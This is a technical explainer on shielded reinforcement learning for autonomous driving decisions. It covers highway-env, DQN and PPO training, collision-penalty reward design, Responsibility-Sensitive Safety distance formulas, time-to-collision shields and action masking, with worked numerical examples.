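# Shielded reinforcement learning for autonomous driving decisions

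## Learned driving policies and the place of a shield

In shielded reinforcement learning, a learned policy proposes actions and a separate component, the shield, blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The policy is learned by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In driving, the learned policy often chooses only tactical actions, which are short manoeuvres such as changing lane, braking or crossing an intersection, and conventional control software does the steering. Researchers train and test these policies mostly in simulators.

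### One decision, step by step

The open-source simulator highway-env, which the Farama Foundation maintains, is small enough to show the whole loop. In the default set-up of its *Highway* task, the ego vehicle (the car the policy controls) shares four lanes with 50 other cars for 40 seconds, and the policy makes one decision a second.

The policy bases each decision on an observation, which Farama's *Observations* page describes as a table with one row per vehicle and columns for position and velocity. In the sample table, the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and another car is 8 metres ahead in the neighbouring lane, travelling at 13.5 m/s. The policy uses such values to choose one of the five tactical actions on Farama's *Actions* page: lane left, lane right, faster, slower, or idle.

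The five actions control the car only indirectly. "Faster" raises the target speed to the next of three settings (20, 25 and 30 m/s), and a lane change sets a new target lane. Low-level controllers then steer and accelerate the car toward these targets over 15 simulation steps per decision. According to Farama's *Control* page, the speed controller sets the acceleration in proportion to the difference between target and actual speed, and the steering controller corrects the car's offset from the lane centre by adjusting its heading. A tactical action therefore commits the car for a full second, and any check made beforehand has to cover that whole second of motion.

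The policy receives a reward at each step. By default, it gets up to 0.4 for speed, rising linearly between 20 and 30 m/s, up to 0.1 for keeping right, and −1 for a collision. In the source code, Farama rescales the total to between 0 and 1 and ends the episode at a crash. According to Farama's *Rewards* page, the total is rescaled because, if rewards could be negative, a policy might learn to crash on purpose to cut short an episode that was going badly.

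### How the policy learns

Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition. Earlier history does not affect these probabilities. The learner tries to maximise the expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

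Q-learning works with the quantity Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. Q-learning starts with arbitrary estimates of these values and, after each step, moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the right-hand side of the equation.

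A highway has far too many states for a table of such estimates, so a deep Q-network (DQN) puts a neural network in the table's place. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give the standard recipe. For each stored transition the training code computes a target and reduces the squared gap between the network's estimate and that target:

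$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s',a'), \qquad L(\theta) = \left(Q_\theta(s,a) - y\right)^2$$

Here θ denotes the network's parameters and θ⁻ an older copy of them, which the code updates only occasionally to keep the target stable. Training samples transitions at random from a buffer of past experience because consecutive moments on a road are nearly identical. When a crash ends the episode, the target is just the final reward.

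Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the other common choice, trains a network that outputs a probability for each action, and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It clips the training objective so that moving an action's probability more than about 10 or 20% from its old value doesn't improve the objective further.

Both methods are model-free, meaning they learn from experience without an explicit model of how traffic moves. Delavari and colleagues classified over 80% of the roughly 100 papers they reviewed as model-free. An engineer cannot extract a forecast of the surrounding cars from a model-free policy and inspect it, so a safety check needs its own forecast.

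### Why a collision penalty is not enough

Penalizing crashes in the reward, the obvious way to make such a policy safe, cannot prevent them during training because the learner has to crash before it can learn from the penalty. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains PPO policies in which one network drives up to 64 cars at once, and they begin by acting at random and crashing often. These crashes only use computing time in a simulator, but on a road they would destroy cars and kill people. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) treats the dependence on crashes as an insurmountable barrier to training on real roads.

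After training, the problem is that the learner maximises expected total reward, which always trades speed off against crashes. Under the default highway-env reward, after rescaling, a car in the left-hand lane earns 0.67 for a second at 20 m/s and 0.93 for a second at 30 m/s. With the discount factor of 0.8 from the DQN example in Farama's *Getting Started* guide, driving at 20 m/s and never crashing is worth 0.67 / (1 − 0.8), or 3.33. Driving at 30 m/s with a crash probability p per decision, where a crash earns nothing and ends the drive, is worth 0.93(1 − p) / (1 − 0.8(1 − p)). The two values are equal when p is about 7%. A DQN that had learned this task perfectly would therefore still choose 30 m/s at a crash risk of 5% a second, although only about one 40-second drive in eight would end without a crash at that risk. A discount factor of 0.99 lowers the break-even point to about 0.4%,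 which still means a crash about every four minutes.

One could raise the penalty for accidents, and *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) shows how large it would have to be. Suppose a drive scores between −1 and 1 without an accident and −r with one, and accidents happen with probability p. Accidents then lower the expected score by pr. If pr is small, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can outscore a careful one, so holding accidents to probability p requires r to be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the score grows roughly as pr², which is larger than r for such a penalty, and the learner has to estimate its improvements from that noisy score. For a target of one accident in a billion drives, the penalty must far exceed a billion, and a learner that met the target would encounter only one accident per billion drives on average.

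Published reward functions have fallen far short of this. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tests nine of them by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine give the crashing car the higher score. The paper then computes, for each function, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Even for the most cautious function, that rate is 2,000 times the estimated rate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One argument for lenient penalties is that, under a harsh one, a policy that has just begun training scores best by standing still and may never learn anything else. The paper proposes starting the penalty low and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, which addresses the standing still but does not reduce the variance.

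*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a pure collision penalty scores a near miss the same as a safe drive. Many designs therefore also penalise a short time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 25 metres behind another travelling at 15 m/s, has a time to collision of 5 seconds. *LA-RL* (2025), a highway study, adds such a term because rewards based only on speed and collisions can produce either erratic exploration up to the moment of a crash or overcautious driving.

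Unshielded policies can still drive well. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites over 3 million simulated kilometres between collision or off-road incidents for Gigaflow, a simulator built for training at very large scale. Human drivers in the United States cover about 800,000 km per police-reported crash, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. The figures are hard to compare because the Gigaflow test used self-play, in which the learned policy also drives the other cars, and because police reports miss many minor collisions. Reward training can evidently make crashes very rare in the traffic it trains on, but it does not provide a bound on their probability before testing.

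### A checker outside the policy

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* concludes from its variance argument that hard constraints belong outside the learner. In its design, a learned policy chooses goals, such as a target speed or which car to give way to. A planner with no learned parts receives these goals and is not allowed to select a trajectory that leaves the road or comes too close to another car.

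A shield applies the same division of labour to single actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mechanism that prevents unsafe actions from reaching the environment, during both training and use, while restricting the policy as little as possible. It can act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions (an action mask), or afterwards, by replacing the chosen action if it is unsafe (action replacement). The shield's position affects how well the policy learns, but the safety test can be the same in both cases.

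Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, controllers that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to reinforcement learning. The method needs a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car never touches a wall", and an abstraction, a coarse finite model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm combines the two into a game between the system and its environment, then computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every possible response leads to a state inside that region.

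Working backwards from unsafe states in this way makes the shield act early. One of the test cases is a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds. Water may flow in at up to 2 litres a second, possibly with none flowing out, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though it is not yet full. For the same reason, a car approaching a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes minimally, in that it forbids an action only if the abstraction allows events that would break the specification whatever the learner did next.

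Alshiekh and colleagues' driving example is tiny. A car circles a block clockwise in a world of 480 by 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. A DQN reads the car's position and heading and chooses among eight headings. The shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. The software synthesised shields for both placements in 2 seconds each. The unshielded learner improved but was still hitting walls when the simulation ended, despite a penalty for each crash. The shielded learner never hit a wall, and it learned faster. In a separate grid-world test, an unshielded learner given a large penalty for unsafe moves failed to reach the shielded learner's score.

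Unlike walls, however, vehicles in real traffic change lanes, so the abstraction becomes the hard part. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model, so the shield cannot protect against a danger the model leaves out. They describe existing uses in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps.

Many driving shields use a simpler test than one obtained by solving a game. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) studies a car that has to join a platoon, a column of automated cars in close formation. It first penalises a short time to collision in the reward, then replaces the penalty with a shield that uses the same thresholds. With neither, collision rates in dense traffic are relatively high. The shield allows a lane change only when the time to collision is at least 2 seconds, and a speed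 adjustment only when it is at least 1 second. With the shield, the collision rate falls to between 0.0 and 0.1%, and DQN completes 92 to 94% of its joins and PPO 94 to 97%. A collision rate that rounds to 0.0% is stronger evidence of safety when it comes from more test runs.

### Simulators and the traffic in them

Test results also depend on how the other cars behave. In highway-env they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula. Its inputs, as *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* lists them, are a car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds, and its output is an acceleration. With the default exponent of 4, the formula on Farama's *Behavior* page comes to:

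$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^4 - a\,(d^*/d)^2, \qquad d^* = d_0 + v\left(T + \frac{\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

The car accelerates towards its preferred speed v₀ and eases off as the actual gap d shrinks towards the desired gap d*. The symbols a and b stand for comfortable acceleration and braking. With the default standstill distance d₀ of 10 metres and time gap T of 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is 47.5 metres for a car following another at a steady 25 m/s. Under a companion rule, MOBIL, a car changes lanes only if its new follower would not have to brake harder than a set limit and the gain in acceleration is large enough. These cars brake when the ego vehicle cuts in, so they account for some of the safety in a highway-env result.

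SUMO, an open-source simulator of whole road networks, by default uses the Krauss car-following model, which caps each car's speed so that it can still stop if the car ahead brakes. SUMO can also apply safety checks to the car controlled by the learned policy. *reward redesign*, an individual project's notes on training a car on a ring road, compares two set-ups that both leave these checks on. A collision rate measured with the checks on depends partly on SUMO as well as on the learned policy.

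CARLA renders photorealistic towns and simulates cameras and laser scanners. Researchers generate its traffic and script its scenarios through a programming interface, so the behaviour of other cars varies from study to study. CommonRoad, a benchmark collection from the Technical University of Munich, includes scenarios with traffic recorded on real roads, which a simulator can replay around the ego vehicle. Replayed cars move as real drivers did, but they do not react to the ego vehicle. If it brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind follows its recorded path and runs into it. Some training set-ups mix replayed and simulated traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) combines replayed cars with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and reports no consistent gain from also letting the learned policy control up to ten of the other cars.

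All these simulators can give a shield the exact position, speed and heading of every nearby car, along with the road layout and the ego vehicle's own state. CARLA adds error-free bounding boxes and object labels, and highway-env can also include other cars' destinations. On a real road, the same quantities come from sensors that miss objects and measure distances inaccurately. The shield may also need information that is missing from the policy's observations. For example, the default highway-env observation has five rows, one of them for the ego vehicle, and omits cars behind, even though a car behind can cause a lane change to fail. Other drivers' next moves are recorded only in replayed traffic, and a shield that looked them up there would not work anywhere else, so it has to assume or predict them.

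## Safe-distance rules as a test for lane changes and merges

A shield can assume limits on how hard nearby drivers brake and how slowly they react, then keep enough distance for the worst case within those limits, without predicting exactly what the drivers will do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the best-known rules of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS starts from five rules of ordinary driving: do not hit the car ahead, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. It turns these into minimum distances and required responses, which a program can check from current positions and speeds.

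### The distance behind another car

In the worst case that RSS allows for, a car travelling at speed v_f suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking assumed for it, until it stops. The car behind it in the same lane, initially travelling at v_r, may accelerate at a rate of up to a during its response time ρ. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking required of it, or harder until it stops too.

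During the response time the rear car covers v_r ρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + ρa. Braking from that speed takes another (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min). The front car covers only v_f²/(2b_max). The rear car stops in time if the gap between the bumpers is larger than the difference:

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

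Comparing stopping points is enough only if the cars cannot touch before they stop. RSS ensures this by requiring b_min to be smaller than b_max. Once the front car is slower than the rear car, it stays slower because it loses speed faster, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both. Hasuo (2022) proves this in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* by considering the four ways the two speeds can change.

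A counterexample shows why the condition on braking matters. Suppose a rear car at 30 m/s brakes immediately at 8 m/s², and the front car, at 20 m/s, brakes at only 4 m/s². Their stopping distances differ by about 6 metres, but the rear car gains 12.5 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so the cars would crash if they started 6 metres apart. The formula therefore no longer guarantees safety if an engineer assumes very hard braking for the ego vehicle and only gentle braking for everyone else.

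With ρ = 0.5 s and a = 2 m/s², a rear car travelling at 30 m/s covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before it brakes. A front car travelling at 25 m/s with b_max = 8 m/s² needs 39.1 metres to stop. If b_min is 6 m/s², the rear car needs another 80.1 metres to stop, so the safe distance is about 56 metres. If b_min is 4 m/s², the rear car's braking distance rises to 120.1 metres and the safe distance to about 96 metres.

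The safe distance also depends on the other parameters. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) cites an average reaction time of 0.83 seconds for automated vehicles in Californian road trials. Using that value instead of 0.5 seconds increases the distance from 56 metres to 70. Raising b_max also lengthens the distance. If b_max were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the distance in this example would be 95 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, because a large b_max covers more of what real drivers might do but makes normal traffic flow impossible. They want regulators to set the values, because the values define what each driver may assume about the others.

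A shield over a tactical policy adds further delay because it checks actions only at intervals. With one check per second, as in the default highway-env set-up, a situation can become dangerous just after a check and go undetected for almost a second. That second should be added to the response time unless the low-level controller brakes on its own. With ρ = 1.5 s, the required distance in the example is 99 metres, nearly double the original figure.

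### What the parameters do to gaps

A merging car needs a safe distance both ahead and behind. Suppose the merging car and all the traffic in the target lane travel at 25 m/s. With the same ρ, a and b_max as before, each distance is 30 metres if b_min is 6 m/s² and 58 metres if it is 4 m/s². If the merging car is 5 metres long, the gap between two vehicles in the target lane must be at least 65 metres in the first case and 121 metres in the second.

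If cars arrive at random at an average rate of 1,500 an hour, about 31% of the gaps are at least 65 metres long, but only about 12% reach 121 metres. The exact shares would differ in real traffic, which bunches. Still, this one change in the assumed braking rate removes more than half of the usable gaps. Because the ramp has a limited length, a cautious parameter can leave a car waiting at the end of it, even if the car's learned policy would otherwise merge well.

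A shield that controls the ego vehicle can avoid some of this caution. It can stop the vehicle from accelerating during the response time, so the maximum acceleration a can be zero when the ego vehicle is behind. This cuts the safe distance from 56 metres to 51. Lin and colleagues describe a similar published variant of RSS, which replaces the maximum acceleration with the car's acceleration at the previous time step.

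### Lateral distance and the proper response

Cars side by side on a motorway are always too close by the longitudinal formula, yet they are in no danger while both keep to their lanes. RSS therefore also defines a safe lateral distance. It assumes that both cars accelerate sideways towards each other at up to a_lat during the response time, then brake sideways at b_lat or harder. At the end, a gap of at least μ must remain, because no car holds a perfectly straight line. If the left-hand car has lateral speed v₁ and the right-hand car v₂, both counted as positive to the right, the distance is

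$$d_{\text{lat}} = \mu + \max\left(0,\; \frac{v_1+v_1'}{2}\rho + \frac{v_1'^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}} - \frac{v_2+v_2'}{2}\rho + \frac{v_2'^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

where v₁′ = v₁ + ρa_lat and v₂′ = v₂ − ρa_lat are the speeds at the end of the response time. With illustrative values of 0.2 m/s² for a_lat, 0.8 m/s² for b_lat and 0.5 seconds for ρ, two cars that hold their lanes need only 6 centimetres in addition to μ. If one of them moves towards the other at 1 m/s, as in a lane change, they need 1.3 metres.

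A situation is dangerous when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. The required reaction, called the proper response in RSS, depends on which distance became too short last. If one car has closed up on another in the same lane, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after its response time, and the front car may not brake harder than b_max. If two cars were already alongside each other and one has drifted across, both must stop moving towards each other. A driver who cuts in must therefore break off the manoeuvre, and the car in the target lane does not have to make room. If the other driver ignores the rules, RSS also requires an evasive manoeuvre if one is possible without endangering a third car.

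Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that no collisions happen if every car always follows the proper response. Two cars that start in a safe situation can collide only after a dangerous moment. The safe distance is just long enough that a response starting at that moment either restores safety or brings the cars to rest without contact. The next stretch of driving then starts from a safe situation again. Each neighbouring car places its own limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all, so a program can check one car at a time.

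The proof covers roads with parallel lanes. Merges and junctions also need priority rules. Relative to the main road, a car approaching from a side road is moving sideways very fast, so without these rules a car on the main road would have to slow down for it even when the side road has a stop sign. With priority rules, the main-road car can keep going, and the side-road car may still pull out if the main-road car has time to stop.

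### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. If it does, the proof fails and a crash is possible. The assumption also fails if the front car hits a stationary lorry, because it then stops far faster than brakes could stop it. Hasuo gives the similar example of a car hit by a comet, which the rule does not cover. The ego vehicle must also be able to achieve b_min on the current road surface, so a value that suits dry asphalt is too high for ice.

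Response times are harder to verify. An engineer can measure the ego vehicle's response time, from sensor to brake, but not that of a driver in the next lane, who may be looking at a phone. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) also says that the rules cannot prevent accidents caused by hardware failures or perception errors. If the sensors miss a car, the safe-distance test cannot account for it.

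Avoiding collisions also requires other drivers to follow the rules. A car with others close on every side cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and a car can only be sure of never being in that position by staying parked. RSS therefore guarantees that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will not be in one. In a single lane, the guarantee requires less of other drivers, because a car that responds properly never hits the car ahead provided that the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. In a lane change, much more depends on the driver behind. A study that counts all crashes may therefore include collisions that the theorem doesn't rule out, and traffic that breaks the assumptions is a common cause of shield failures.

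### A test for lane changes

Together, the two distances imply a test that a shield can run before it allows a lane change. While the longitudinal distance to a vehicle in the target lane is too short, the ego vehicle has to keep a safe lateral distance from it, so it cannot enter the lane. The shield checks three vehicles:

- **The leader in the present lane.** The ego vehicle is the rear car in the formula, and the distance has to hold until it has left the lane completely.
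- **The front vehicle in the target lane.** The ego vehicle is again the rear car.
- **The rear vehicle in the target lane.** The roles reverse. The other vehicle's speed becomes v_r and the ego vehicle's becomes v_f, while ρ, a and b_min now describe the other driver.

The vehicle behind in the target lane often imposes the strictest gap requirement. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and a human driver is approaching from behind in that lane at 30 m/s. If the driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 120 metres, more than twice the 56 metres in the first example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a related braking distance and likewise reverses the conditions for vehicles behind.

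A lane change also takes time, so a gap that is long enough at the start may be too short a few seconds later. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) addresses this with an action mask for a heavy truck on a simulated three-lane highway. The truck moves sideways at 0.8 m/s and needs 4 seconds to cross a 3.2-metre lane. At that speed, a truck 2.5 metres wide enters the target lane after about 0.4 seconds and leaves the old one after about 3.6 seconds. Assuming constant speeds, the mask projects the gap to the vehicle ahead in the old lane up to the moment of exit, the gap to the vehicle ahead in the target lane at both entry and completion, and the gap to the vehicle behind at entry.

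The mask compares each projected gap with the desired gap of the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula behind highway-env's traffic, instead of the RSS distance. It therefore checks whether the following distance is comfortable, not whether the following vehicle could stop in time if the one ahead braked hard. As printed, the conditions also measure distances between front bumpers without subtracting vehicle lengths, so the truck's length counts as free space in the gap behind it. Anyone who reuses the mask would need to correct for this.

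Pathare and colleagues trained a PPO policy that adapts to different weightings of safety, energy cost and driving time. When they removed the mask, fewer of the resulting driving styles were collision-free. This is only weak evidence for the mask, because they tested each style in just five episodes.

Lin and colleagues apply RSS to merging in a conventional motion planner with no learned parts. If the ego vehicle will merge ahead of a main-road car, the planner assumes that this car accelerates as hard as it can during the first half of the lane change, and requires a safe distance when the ego vehicle crosses the line. If it will merge behind, the planner requires a safe distance at the end of the lane change. If no gap meets these conditions, the ego vehicle has to stop before the ramp ends. In simulated merges, the planner cut merging time by 73.5% and merging length by 53%. RSS conditions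 therefore don't have to make a merge slow, though a planner that designs its whole path around them has more freedom than a shield that can only accept or refuse a finished proposal.

### RSS checks over learned policies

*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) is an early example of adding rules modelled on RSS to a learned highway policy. Like RSS, the rules are meant only to ensure that the automated car is never to blame for an accident.

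The most detailed test comes from an intersection. In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues from the supplier ZF and the Technical University of Munich trained DQN policies to cross a four-way junction without signs or signals, where German law gives priority to traffic from the right. CARLA simulated the ego vehicle's physics, and SUMO controlled one to ten other vehicles, all of which followed the priority rule. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy chose to drive at 5 m/s, creep at 1 m/s or brake to a stop.

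The shield is a form of action replacement. An open-source RSS library classifies the current situation as dangerous or not. If it is dangerous and the policy has not chosen to brake, the shield replaces the chosen action with braking. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the same check to penalise the policy without overriding it. They trained each version for 20,000 episodes, then tested it for 2,000, with a limit of 60 seconds per crossing.

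| Version | Collision rate | Goal-reaching rate | Episodes with a priority violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 10.9% | 88.6% | 33.3% |
| DQN with a reward for giving way | 2.9% | 97.1% | 9.6% |
| The same, with an RSS penalty only | 11.7% | 88.2% | 28.2% |
| The same, with RSS braking only | 0% | 96.4% | 4.5% |
| The same, with RSS braking and penalty | 0% | 98.6% | 2.6% |

Even without the shield, a small reward for each moment spent giving way cut collisions from 10.9% to 2.9%. The braking override removed the rest but caused delays. With the override alone, 3.6% of crossings timed out, compared with 1.4% with the override and the penalty and none with only the reward for giving way. Zhang and colleagues do not report average speeds or how often the shield intervened, so time-outs are the only measure of lost efficiency.

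Using the RSS penalty without the override produced worse results than using no RSS. According to Zhang and colleagues, the penalty accumulated for as long as the car was in a dangerous situation. A car that had already crossed the stop line could end the penalty soonest by driving on, into the path of the vehicle it should have let pass. With the override, the same penalty helped because the car could no longer escape it by driving on. This is direct evidence that a safety rule in the reward and the same rule in a shield can have opposite effects.

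However, the conditions favoured the shield. At 5 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 3 metres, so it can nearly always brake in time. The other vehicles also obeyed the priority rule, as the RSS theorem requires. Neither condition holds for a lane change at 30 m/s in front of an impatient driver, where braking may itself cause a rear-end collision.

Lin and colleagues describe a 2024 study by He, Huang and Lv that uses RSS as a mask over reinforcement learning, blocking unsafe actions during both training and testing. *PALCAS* (2026), a lane-change system for connected cars, puts RSS into the reward instead. It computes RSS distances along and across the road at every step and rewards the policy for keeping them. Because the reward only encourages safe distances, the policy can still give them up for speed.

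### Time to collision and headway

Many shields use a simpler threshold than RSS, such as a minimum time to collision or a minimum headway (the gap divided by the follower's speed, as in the two-second rule). Both need fewer assumptions about braking than RSS, but both can be badly wrong about whether a gap is safe.

Time to collision is a weak test of safe distance because it is infinite when both cars travel at the same speed, however close they are. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. A system that reacts when the time to collision falls to 2 seconds does nothing until the cars are 2 centimetres apart. Unlike the RSS distance, time to collision does not account for sudden braking by the car in front.

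The table compares the minimum gaps for a car travelling at 30 m/s, with b_min = 6 m/s² and the other RSS parameters as in the worked example.

| Speed of the front car | RSS distance | Time to collision of 2 s | Headway of 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 39 m | 0 m | 60 m |
| 25 m/s | 56 m | 10 m | 60 m |
| 15 m/s | 81 m | 30 m | 60 m |
| 0 m/s | 95 m | 60 m | 60 m |

The time-to-collision test allows a shorter gap than RSS in every row. In the second row, with the cars 10 metres apart, they collide if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car holds its speed for half a second before braking at 6 m/s². The impact comes after about 1.2 seconds, at a closing speed of roughly 10 m/s. The headway rule is stricter than RSS when the speeds match and too lenient when the front car is much slower, because it does not depend on the front car's speed.

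Even so, shields based on time to collision have produced very low collision rates in simulation. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) masks any lane change with less than 2.5 seconds to collision with a vehicle in the target lane. Over 100 test episodes at each share of automated cars, its learned policies had no collisions, while the rule-based lane-changing model MOBIL had collisions in up to 2% of episodes. MOBIL's crashes came from conflicts during lane changes and merges, which is where the mask acts. But cruise control also kept the following distance, a central arbiter stopped two cars from taking the same gap, and the reward penalised risky driving, so the test does not isolate the mask's effect.

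*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* shows the tradeoff of such a shield more clearly. In the heaviest platoon traffic, there were almost no collisions with the shield, but vehicles abandoned 2.8 to 8.3% of attempts to join, depending on the algorithm and traffic. The unshielded policy would have completed some of these joins, but at a dangerously short time to collision. PPO with the reward penalty that the shield replaced completed slightly more joins, above 97.5%, but also collided more often, in up to 1% of cases.

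A shield with ordinary RSS parameters could not have been used for joining the platoon. The reward in that study favours joining 10 to 20 metres behind the platoon's last car, and the car then closes the gap to about 5 metres. At 25 m/s, RSS with a b_min of 6 m/s² requires 30 metres, so it would forbid both gaps. Platoons rely on cars that communicate, react almost at once and brake alike, so a safe-distance rule for them needs parameters that reflect this. The time-to-collision test permits the short gaps because it does not account for sudden braking, which the cruise control has to handle after the lane change.

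## Masking unsafe actions in deep reinforcement learning

A safe-distance test passes or fails each tactical action, and an action mask restricts the policy to the actions that pass. This is easy to implement when there are only five actions, as in highway-env. The learning algorithm must also include the mask, because a network trained as if every action were available learns the wrong values for a car that will always drive with a shield.

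### Masking in a DQN

Before each decision, the shield tests every action in the current state s and collects those that pass in a permitted set, P(s). The car then takes the action with the highest Q-value in P(s). When the DQN explores, it draws its random action from P(s) too. Finally, the learning target takes its maximum only over the actions permitted in the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in P(s')} Q_{\theta^-}(s',a')$$

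*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes masking for a DQN in this form. The training code needs P(s′) for every transition it samples, so it either stores the set with the transition or recomputes it from the positions and speeds in s′. If P(s′) is empty, the maximum does not exist, so the shield must leave at least one action, such as a fail-safe manoeuvre, available in every state it lets the car reach.

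Masking action choice and exploration is enough to prevent the car from taking forbidden actions. The training target should be masked too, because it determines what the car does several seconds before the mask blocks an action.

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane and closing on a slow lorry, while a faster car approaches from behind in the left lane. In state 1 there is still room to change left. One decision later, in state 2, the faster car is alongside and the mask forbids the change. The network's estimates for state 2 are:

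| Action in state 2 | Estimated Q-value | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 4 | Yes |
| Slower | 3 | Yes |
| Lane right | 2 | Yes |
| Lane left | 10 | No |

The estimate of 10 is far too high, but no experience corrects it. The car never changes to the left lane in state 2, so the network extrapolates from similar states in which the lane was free and the change was rewarded.

Suppose keeping the lane in state 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, with γ = 0.9. The unmasked target for keeping the lane is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the masked target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Moving to the left lane in state 1 earns 0.5 and leads to an open lane where the best permitted action is worth 7, so its target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8. The other two actions are worth less.

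A policy trained on the unmasked target keeps its lane, because 10 is more than 6.8. It then gets stuck behind the lorry and collects 4.6. A policy trained on the masked target changes left while it still can and collects 6.8. The error also affects the values of earlier states. If one decision leads from an earlier state to state 1 with a reward of 1, the unmasked target for that decision is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the masked target is 1 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 7.12. Neither policy breaks the mask, so the difference would not show up in a collision rate. However, the policy trained on the unmasked target is slower and keeps driving into places where the shield has to intervene.

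Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, use a small MDP to prove that masking only action selection, and not the learning target, can miss the best safe policy. One branch of the MDP leads through an unsafe state to a return of +3, and its only safe exit returns +1. Another branch is safe throughout and returns +2. Ordinary Q-learning learns to take the first branch. If a mask then blocks the unsafe state, the policy is already on that branch and can only get +1. With the masked target, the +3 doesn't propagate to the values of earlier states, so the policy takes the +2 branch. Even a network with perfect estimates would need the masked target, because the reward contains no penalty for the unsafe state and +3 is therefore the true value of the forbidden path.

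### Masking in PPO

In PPO, a mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they again add up to 1:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in P(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in P(s)$$

If the network gives a probability of 0.15 to keeping the lane, 0.05 to slowing down, 0.20 to changing right and 0.60 to changing left, and the mask forbids changing left, the other three probabilities become 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. Programmers usually get the same result by giving each forbidden action a huge negative score before the network converts scores into probabilities.

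The update also has to use the masked probabilities. PPO clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the car took it. Suppose the car changed lanes to the right with a masked probability of 0.5, but the training code used the unmasked value of 0.20 as the new probability. Even before the update changed the network, the ratio would be 0.4 instead of 1, which is outside the clipping range.

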